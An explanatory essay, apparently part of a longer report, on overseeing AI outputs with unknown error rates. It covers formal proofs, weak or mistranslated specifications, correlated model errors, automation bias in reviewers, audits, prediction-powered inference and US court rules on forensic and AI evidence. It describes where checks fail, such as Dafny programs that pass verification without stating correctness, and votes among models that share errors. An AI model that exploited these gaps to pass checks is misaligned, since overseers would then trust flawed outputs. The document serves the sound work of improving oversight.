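Software can check some outputs. If a model gives factors for a large number, a computer can multiply them and compare the result with that number. Software can also check mathematical proofs written in a language such as Lean or Rocq, where a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A proof that passes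 is therefore equally trustworthy whether the model that wrote it fails 99 times out of 100 or never fails, so the overseer doesn't need to know e(x).

Proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The project began with existing *fuzz tests*, programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can't rule out crashes on inputs it doesn't try. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 such tests that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. Kohli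 and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) reports over three million lines of Lean proof for the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. Someone still has to read the statement that those lines prove, but not the lines themselves.

Claude's proofs show only that the test programs don't crash, not that the libraries give correct results. They also rely on a model of how a RISC-V chip and Linux behave, which could be wrong. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles does credit the project with reducing what has to be taken on trust. Because the proofs concern the compiled program, a bug in the compiler can't invalidate them.

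### Proving the wrong thing

A program can pass formal verification without being shown to do what the user wanted. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer can add an *ensures clause* stating what must be true of a program's result, and Dafny then checks that the program always satisfies it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method for writing verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on a benchmark of simple programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no ensures clause. For those programs, Dafny had checked things like whether they would finish running, but not whether their answers were right.

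Requiring an ensures clause helps only if the clause is strong enough. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the clause requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 passes. Vempaty and colleagues' system always ties the proof to a separate specification, yet 11% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably explain many of these failures, though faulty tests or translation errors could also cause them.

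Translating ordinary language into a formal statement can also hide a mistake. *FaithformBench* (Cornish et al., 2026) requires a faithful translation to turn an invalid step into a false, unprovable statement. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes one of its examples. A translation model received the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45) and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. The models that were best at translating correct steps made false steps provable most often.

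Changing the order of a few words can do similar damage. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval reaches a maximum, so some x gives a value at least as high as every y. If the translation instead reads "for every y, some x gives a value at least as high", it is trivially true, because x can equal y.

These mistakes are easier to find than errors in a long proof because the statement is usually short. An overseer can also test the statement by feeding it answers known to be wrong. For example, a condition for "largest number" is too weak if it accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. A different model can help write the wrong answers, but its judgment of the statement shouldn't be final. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language-model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that other models had written.

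### A second examiner

Nobody can define a fingerprint match precisely enough for software to prove one, so laboratories ask a second examiner. In the FBI's fingerprint study, an independent second examiner would have caught all six false positives, because no other examiner made the same mistake on any of those pairs. Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner would repeat 19% of false negatives, so an independent check should also catch the other 81%. The check helps partly because a few examiners make a disproportionate share of these errors, so a colleague picked at random is usually better than the examiner who made the error.

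Six errors are too few to show that a second examiner will nearly always catch a false positive. Even if 39% of false positives involved pairs that mislead most examiners, a sample of six would contain no such pairs about one time in twenty. Such pairs do exist. In the Madrid bombing case, two other FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all agreed with the mistaken identification.

The FBI colleagues in that case knew the first examiner's answer. In *blind verification*, the second examiner doesn't know it. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes the only experiment on how this affects firearms examiners, which used real European casework. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times as high when that examiner was blind. For example, if 2% of open checks ended in disagreement, about 9% of blind ones would. The difference was larger when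 the first examiner had the higher professional status, which suggests that second examiners were deferring to the first. But nobody knew the correct answers in these cases, so we can't tell how many of the extra disagreements exposed mistakes.

The National Institute of Justice's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* reports that a separate fingerprint study by the Miami-Dade police found no false positives and a 3% false negative rate after independent review. Hendricks and Neumann point out that many participants in that study returned only part of their work, so both figures are less reliable than they look.

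Blind verification requires a complete second examination and keeping the first answer hidden from the second examiner. An open check is often quicker, and it may be enough when the second examiner can check the first examiner's reasons one by one, like the steps of a proof. An open check is weakest when the conclusion rests on an overall impression. The Texas Forensic Science Commission now expects laboratories seeking accreditation to develop a policy on blind verification.

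### A second model

Asking another AI model is much cheaper than asking another examiner, and the overseer can keep it blind by not showing it the first answer. The second answer is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of benchmark results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random from three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between the more accurate models.

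Later work found even more overlap on a narrower subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but a user could not have known which one to believe. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because identifying it as the best required the answer key. Voting can still protect a user who might otherwise pick a poor model.

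A calculation shows how much shared errors weaken a vote. Suppose each model errs on 5% of items. Some of these errors are on items that every model gets wrong, and the rest occur independently. The vote fails when most models are wrong.

| Share of each model's errors that all models make | Error of a three-model vote | Error of a fifteen-model vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | less than 0.001% |
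| 10% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If the models share even a tenth of their errors, the fifteen-model vote goes from almost perfect to wrong on one item in 200, and adding more models can't lower that rate. Adding one model that fails on different items helps an overseer more than adding a dozen similar ones.

Another option is to run two models and have a person check only the items on which they disagree. If the models share half of their errors and never otherwise agree on a wrong answer, they disagree on about 5% of items, and the answers they agree on are wrong 2.6% of the time, compared with 5% for either model alone. This reduction is useful, but it leaves far less certainty than agreement between two apparently independent sources might suggest.

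Agreement among models can reveal mistakes in the answer key too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen randomly among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 picked the same one. The study found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed.

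### Human reviewers

Many organisations rely on a person to approve each output, but experiments suggest that people miss many errors when they see the system's answer first. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

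Knowing how AI systems fail doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from their errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians averaged 73%, and the others averaged 85%. If all of the harm came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were roughly 23 points lower.

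A good track record makes checking less reliable. In a 2022 experiment with 181 recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that those who received advice from a better AI system put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately than those with a worse one. People also overlook things simply because they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for a tool in cluttered images similar to airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

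If reviewers of AI outputs behaved in the same way, reducing a system's error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the share of outputs with undetected errors from 1.6% to 0.3%. The new system would still be safer, but undetected errors would fall only about fivefold, compared with tenfold for all errors. A company that measured its reviewers' catch rate on the old system would overestimate the share of errors they catch on the new one.

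Overseers can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the real outputs, much as Houston's laboratory does with mock cases. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 12 real ones, they are catching about 80%, so there were probably about 15 real errors and reviewers probably missed about three. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. Reviewers can also record their own answer before seeing the system's, which makes the review blind but requires doing the whole task again.

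### Random audits

An overseer who can't afford to check everything can check a random sample. If some type of error affects a share p of outputs, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An error type that affects 1% of outputs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 checks. A type that affects 0.1% needs about 3,000 checks to have the same chance. The auditor also has to recognise the error. If auditors notice the 1% type only 60% of the time, the chance of finding it in 300 checks drops to 84%.

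Most items in a purely random sample are harmless, so the overseer may want to check more of the outputs that look suspicious or could do serious damage. The results then need weighting. Suppose software flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and auditors check 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. To estimate the overall error rate, each flagged output they check should count as 2.5 outputs, and each unflagged one as 47.5.

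| Group | Outputs | Errors found in 200 checks | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 40 (20%) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 2 (1%) | 95 |

The estimated error rate is 195 in 10,000, or just under 2%. Dividing the 42 errors found by the 400 checks would give 10.5%. Nearly half of the estimated errors, about 95, seem to be in unflagged outputs, and an overseer who audited only flagged outputs would not have known about them. The estimate of 95 is rough because it is based on only two errors found, but it is reason enough to check more unflagged outputs.

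Audits are good at finding types of error that nobody had thought of, and the overseer can then search for other examples or have the system repaired. But they don't show that any unchecked output is correct.

### Correcting cheap grades with a few expert ones

Expert checks are expensive, while a language model can grade every output for very little but makes mistakes of its own. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The automatic grader marks all of the outputs, and experts mark a random sample of them. The estimated error rate is

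share of all outputs the grader marks wrong + (share of the sample experts mark wrong − share of the sample the grader marks wrong).

The part in brackets corrects the grader's bias, whatever its cause, if the experts are right. Suppose the grader marks 5.8% of 10,000 outputs wrong. Experts check 200 of them and find ten errors (5%). The grader caught nine of these ten but also marked two good outputs wrong, so it marked 11 of the 200 wrong (5.5%). The estimate is 5.8% + (5% − 5.5%) = 5.3%, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. The experts' 200 grades alone would give a margin of about 3 points, and narrowing it to 1.8 would take nearly 600 expert grades.

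The method helps little when the grader is about as unreliable as the system. The benefit depends on the spread of the differences between the experts' grades and the grader's. In the example, the two sets of grades differed on three outputs, while the system made ten errors. If they had differed on ten, the margin would have been about as wide as without the grader. A later version of the method gives a poor grader less weight, so it does little harm. As AI systems improve, their graders have to improve at least as fast to remain equally useful.

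Like any audit, this produces an average error rate. It can't turn an automatic grade on one output into an expert one.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

Checking makes most sense when it takes much less effort than the task itself. Multiplying two factors is far easier than finding them, and a proof assistant's kernel can check a proof that took thousands of attempts to write. A reviewer can quickly confirm each statement in a summary of a long medical record, but has to read the whole record to find what the summary left out. For a forensic bullet comparison, the only real check is to repeat it.

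Let e be the chance that the output is wrong, c the cost of checking it, k the share of errors that the check catches, d the cost of doing the task by hand, and h the harm from using a wrong output. If work done by hand is always right and the check raises no false alarms, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Use the output unchecked | eh |
| Check it, and redo the task if the check finds an error | c + ked + (1 − k)eh |
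| Do the task by hand | d |

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, the AI's output has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a check catches 80% of errors. If the check takes ten minutes, it is the best choice when the harm from an error is equivalent to between about 5 and 79 hours of lost work. If the harm is smaller, the check isn't worth the time. If it is larger, a person should do the task, because the errors the check misses would do too much harm. A check that takes 50 minutes is never the best choice. The overseer should then use the output unchecked if the harm from an error is less than 20 hours, and otherwise do the work by hand.

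## How courts treat methods with unknown error rates

A judge deciding whether a jury may hear an expert has much the same options as an overseer of AI. The judge can admit the expert's conclusion, admit it with conditions, or exclude it, usually without knowing how likely it is to be wrong. American judges have made this choice about fingerprints, bullets and DNA for decades. In firearms cases, they have made opposite rulings after considering much the same studies.

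### The rules a judge applies

For most of the twentieth century, American courts admitted a scientific method if experts in the field generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess reliability for themselves. Stuckey (2025), in *Abruquah and the Uncertain Future of Forensic Feature-Comparison Evidence*, lists the five considerations the Court offered:

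- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether researchers have published it and had it peer reviewed
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards that control its use
- whether scientists in the field widely accept it

The Court set no maximum error rate and didn't explain what a judge should do when nobody knows the rate. It also described cross-examination and contrary evidence as the traditional way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence", and many later judges relied on that phrase.

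*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience, including firearms examiners. A passenger died after a tyre blew out on a minivan, and an analyst who inspected the tyre by sight and touch blamed a defect. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to exclude this opinion. It asked whether the analyst's approach could support a conclusion about this particular tyre, not whether such inspections are reasonable in general. The judge therefore has to consider the item as well as the method, which is close to what PCAST later called validity as applied.

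Since it was amended in December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has required the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been treating such requirements as questions of *weight*, meaning how much a jury should believe evidence it has already heard. The amendment makes clear that they are questions of *admissibility*, which the judge must settle first. In its note to the amendment, the committee adds that a judge should, where possible, receive an estimate of a forensic method's error rate.

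"More likely than not" is a modest standard. Suppose the studies leave a judge 60% sure that a method errs on 1% of cases like this one and 40% sure that it errs on 15%. If the judge considers 1% acceptable, the party offering the evidence has met its burden. But the chance of error is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 15% = 6.6%, and a jury that knows only that the judge admitted the evidence can't calculate that. The jury therefore still needs to be told about the remaining doubt, even when the question is treated as one of admissibility rather than weight.

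### Admitting the evidence and leaving doubts to cross-examination

In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ruled in *United States v. Llera Plaza* that fingerprint examiners could point out similarities between prints but could not say that two prints came from the same person. Nobody had properly tested how often such statements were wrong. The government asked Pollak to reconsider, and in March, after hearing more evidence, he reversed the ruling.

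The second ruling relied partly on proficiency tests of FBI examiners, who made very few errors. A former Scotland Yard examiner had testified that the tests were much too easy. Pollak accepted that they could have been more demanding, but found no evidence that the FBI's error rate was unacceptably high. He said that excluding fingerprint evidence until researchers had done better studies would "make the best the enemy of the good".

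Fingerprint examiners made few false identifications when the FBI tested them on a large scale, so the result of the second ruling looks reasonable in hindsight. Its reasoning is weaker, since people who use a method gain nothing by measuring its error rate if a court will admit the method because nobody has shown that the rate is high. The FBI study came nine years after the ruling, and the Madrid error, not a court, prompted it.

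A Texas court held in *Williams* (2017) that a party offering forensic evidence doesn't have to supply an error rate. This is defensible as law, since error rates are one of several factors and judges may decide how much weight to give each. But it leaves a defence lawyer few ways to challenge the evidence. Cross-examination can bring out a bad error rate if somebody has measured one. Otherwise, the lawyer can only get the examiner to admit that the rate is unknown, and the examiner can reply that they know of no mistakes in their own work.

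The court had much more evidence about error rates in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), which concerned the DNA program STRmix. Police had found a gun in a chest, with DNA from three people on it. The program attributed about 7% of the DNA to Daniel Gissantaner and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of his having contributed. The trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision, citing a study in which STRmix had correctly excluded 99.1% of some 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a mixture.

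That 99.1% is an average over many mixtures, and PCAST had considered such software established only when the smallest of three contributors supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Later research satisfied the appeals court, which also noted that most of the study's false inclusions came with low likelihood ratios. That is a better argument than the average because it is more relevant to the result in this case, a ratio of 49 million, which is far above the range where the program usually went wrong. Even so, the most relevant figure would have been how often the program gives high ratios to non-contributors when one contributor supplied only 7% of the DNA.

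### Limiting what the expert may say

Some judges let a firearms examiner testify but limit what the examiner may conclude. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), Judge Todd Edelman of the Superior Court in Washington, D.C., found that studies of firearms examiners didn't establish a dependable error rate, partly because of how the studies treated inconclusive answers. He let the examiner say at most that the defendant's gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case.

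Four years later, the Supreme Court of Maryland limited testimony identifying the gun that fired a bullet throughout the state. A jury had convicted Kobina Abruquah of murder after an examiner testified that bullets from the scene came from his revolver. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the majority accepted that an examiner can reliably say whether marks on bullets are consistent with a particular gun. But it found that the studies didn't support the unqualified claim that this gun had fired them, and it ordered a new trial. Maryland judges consider the five *Daubert* factors and five others, including whether an expert has stretched an accepted premise to an unjustified conclusion, which describes the majority's main objection well. Stuckey calls the result the first statewide ban on identification testimony about bullets.

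The court split four to three. The dissenters argued that an appeals court should overturn such a decision only if the trial judge had acted unreasonably, and that the majority had substituted its own reading of the studies for that of the judge, who had heard the experts in person. Justice Steven Gould also considered the studies' error rates good enough for a jury to hear. The firearms examiners' association had made a related complaint in 2016, accusing PCAST of ignoring much of the existing research.

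If appeals courts deferred to trial judges, as the dissenters' first point implies, two judges could read the same studies, reach opposite conclusions about whether the method works, and both be upheld. Deference makes sense for facts peculiar to one case, such as whether an examiner followed the procedure, but less sense for the error rate of a method that examiners use in the same way across a state. Stuckey agrees with the majority and would exclude identifications until a comprehensive study establishes how similar mass-produced guns are.

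The permitted wording, "not excluded", can understate the evidence as badly as "identification" overstates it. In the FBI/Ames study, a gun was "not excluded" whenever the examiner gave any answer other than elimination. The counts for cartridge cases show how much evidence each statement provides if taken literally.

| Examiner's statement | True of same-gun comparisons | True of different-gun comparisons | Likelihood ratio |
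|---|---|---|---|
| "I identified this gun as the source" | 74.4% | 0.9% | 81 |
| "I could not exclude this gun" | 98.2% | 51.5% | 1.9 |

When an examiner finds close agreement but may say only that the gun "cannot be excluded", the examiner is describing a result that also occurs in half of all comparisons between different guns. Even at the critics' worst-case false positive rate of 18%, an identification would be about twice as strong evidence as the permitted statement. A court could avoid both errors by letting the examiner report the conclusion along with the table and its weaknesses.

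### Whether softer wording changes verdicts

Limits on wording help only if jurors notice them. Brandon Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and William Crozier tested whether they do in two experiments published in 2020. They gave mock jurors a criminal case with firearms evidence and varied how the examiner expressed the conclusion, with about 200 jurors for each version. Some versions used examiners' traditional language, and others used wording that government bodies had recommended or judges had required.

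Mock jurors convicted more often when a firearms examiner declared a match. Whether the examiner did so in strong or cautious terms made no detectable difference. Only the most restrictive wording, that the examiner could not exclude the defendant's gun, reduced both guilty verdicts and jurors' estimates of the likelihood that the gun had fired the bullet. Cross-examination didn't change these findings.

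The participants came from an online panel and did not deliberate, so the experiments are only moderate evidence about real trials. They still raise doubts about two common compromises. When judges ask an examiner to drop phrases such as "to a scientific certainty", the change may not affect the verdict. Judges who leave an unknown error rate to cross-examination assume that jurors will give the testimony less weight, but these mock jurors didn't. The wording from *Tibbs* did have an effect, but the experiment doesn't show whether jurors then gave the evidence the right weight or too little.

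### Excluding the evidence

In *People v. Winfield* (2023), Judge William Hooks of Cook County, Illinois, excluded the firearms comparison entirely. Illinois still uses the older general acceptance test, so the defence challenged whether scientists outside the profession accepted the method. Four statisticians supplied the statement described earlier. Hooks concluded that the field had not established the method's reliability and that the testimony would influence jurors far more than it should.

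Exclusion is the only one of the three responses that doesn't rely on jurors to give the evidence less weight. It also gives prosecutors and laboratories a strong reason to pay for better studies. But the jury loses information that could have favoured either side. A court that excludes all comparisons also excludes an examiner's testimony that the defendant's gun did not fire the bullet.

The choice between limiting testimony about a match and excluding it should therefore depend on how well jurors can use a qualified statement. A judge who knows only that the error rate is between 1% and 18% has good reason to exclude the testimony if jurors would treat every match as proof, but can admit it if they can take that range into account.

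### AI output as evidence

If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 already applies to the expert's opinion, but there is a gap for other witnesses. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Furman gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

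In August 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published for comment a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would have required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the same standards as expert testimony, according to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025). The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The disputes were mainly about three questions.

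Commenters disagreed about whether the problem Rule 707 addresses exists yet. The Department of Justice told the committee in May 2026 that it would rather have no Rule 707, because it considered the problem hypothetical and thought judges could already insist on an expert. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) likewise called it improbable that anyone would offer such technical evidence without an expert. The Federal Defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, said they were already seeing it. Their representative, Nicole Owens, said that a straightforward copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but distinguished this from using an AI tool to search the copy for patterns and infer who is connected to whom. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also described the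 problem as current, especially in criminal cases.

Washington Legal Foundation (2026) urged the committee to reject the proposed rule, arguing that it would encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that states how to admit AI output without an expert could seem to encourage the practice. Some commenters therefore wanted to require an expert every time. Others replied that good validation tests could establish reliability without one.

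The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, called the draft rule overly broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commenters also thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, as it might have included emails and faxes.

The committee then redrafted the rule. The new version, printed in Furman, applies to "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. A party offering AI output without an expert must show that the output will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Meeting these requirements "ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert" to explain the system to the judge, but "in exceptional circumstances" other proof is enough. The party must also give the other side fair notice.

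The definition of artificial intelligence, taken from a 2020 statute, is broad. It includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A separate clause exempts facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps. The Justice Department's representative objected that this exemption is too subjective to protect established technologies.

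The draft note that accompanies the rule is the most useful part for anyone validating an AI system. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. They should also find out what records the system keeps and whether someone else could reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown it to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by presenting validation studies in which the system had a low error rate.

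That exception matches PCAST's argument for black-box studies. Because the circumstances must be similar, the judge has to choose the reference class, and the note gives no guidance on how similar they must be.

On May 7, 2026, the advisory committee unanimously decided to study the new draft further instead of publishing it. Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, decided in early June to take no action and sent the rule back for revision. The advisory committee had recommended this. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

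The committee scheduled a conference with AI specialists and practising lawyers for October 15 and planned to discuss this draft, a possible rule on deepfakes, and whether either is necessary, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In Ontario, by contrast, a committee has prepared civil rules on AI-generated evidence and expected to have the text ready in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

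Bellin instead proposes treating an AI system's statements as hearsay. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them unless one of many exceptions applies. Extending this rule to AI would stop the officer from quoting ChatGPT but wouldn't ban all AI evidence. The advisory committee had considered hearsay rules a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring in the original speaker for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

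The committee's objection is only partly right. A lawyer can ask a language model further questions, reword the original question or run it fifty times, none of which is possible with most absent witnesses. This would expose errors that vary between runs, but not errors the model repeats every time.

### What an overseer of AI can borrow

The most useful idea is that the party offering the output must show that it is reliable. A developer can test a model far more cheaply than its users can, and if missing evidence counted in the developer's favour, as it did for the FBI in *Llera Plaza*, the developer would have less reason to run the test. A hospital buying a system to summarise records could therefore refuse any use for which the developer hasn't published an error rate on similar records. The required proof should depend on the possible harm, since a large study would be wasteful for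 a model that only suggests newsletter titles.

An overseer also has to decide which doubts to settle before admitting an output and which to leave to whoever reads it. Readers can take a doubt into account if they know how large it is and have the time and skill to act on it. A specialist who can order another test can do this with a flagged diagnosis, but a patient reading it at home usually can't, so the overseer should settle more of the doubts before a patient sees it. The experiments with radiologists and mock jurors suggest that even attentive readers discount a wrong answer less than they should. An overseer can also send a doubtful output to someone who will check it before anybody relies on it, an option that judges mostly lack.

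The rulings on wording apply to the claims that accompany an output. A general notice that a model "can make mistakes" resembles the cautious phrases that made no difference to mock jurors, and it applies equally to the model's best and worst answers. A more informative label would name the class of items tested and the result, such as "wrong on 6 of 400 typed discharge letters". When an output falls outside every tested class, the label should state that instead of giving the error rate for the most similar class.

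Courts are a poor model for AI oversight in one important respect. A trial judge rules once on an expert's method, before a verdict that is hard to undo, and seldom learns whether the expert was right. Later judges cite the ruling, so an early decision can keep a method admissible for decades. An overseer can approve an AI system provisionally, keep auditing it, and withdraw approval when the results change.

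Suppose an overseer accepts a system with an error rate of 1%, checks 50 random outputs a week and suspends the system if three or more are wrong. While the rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs about once every 72 weeks. If an update raises the rate to 5%, the overseer has a 46% chance of suspending the system in the first week and a 91% chance within four. A stricter trigger would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms. Rerunning part of the original test after each update could catch the change before users receive the extra errors.
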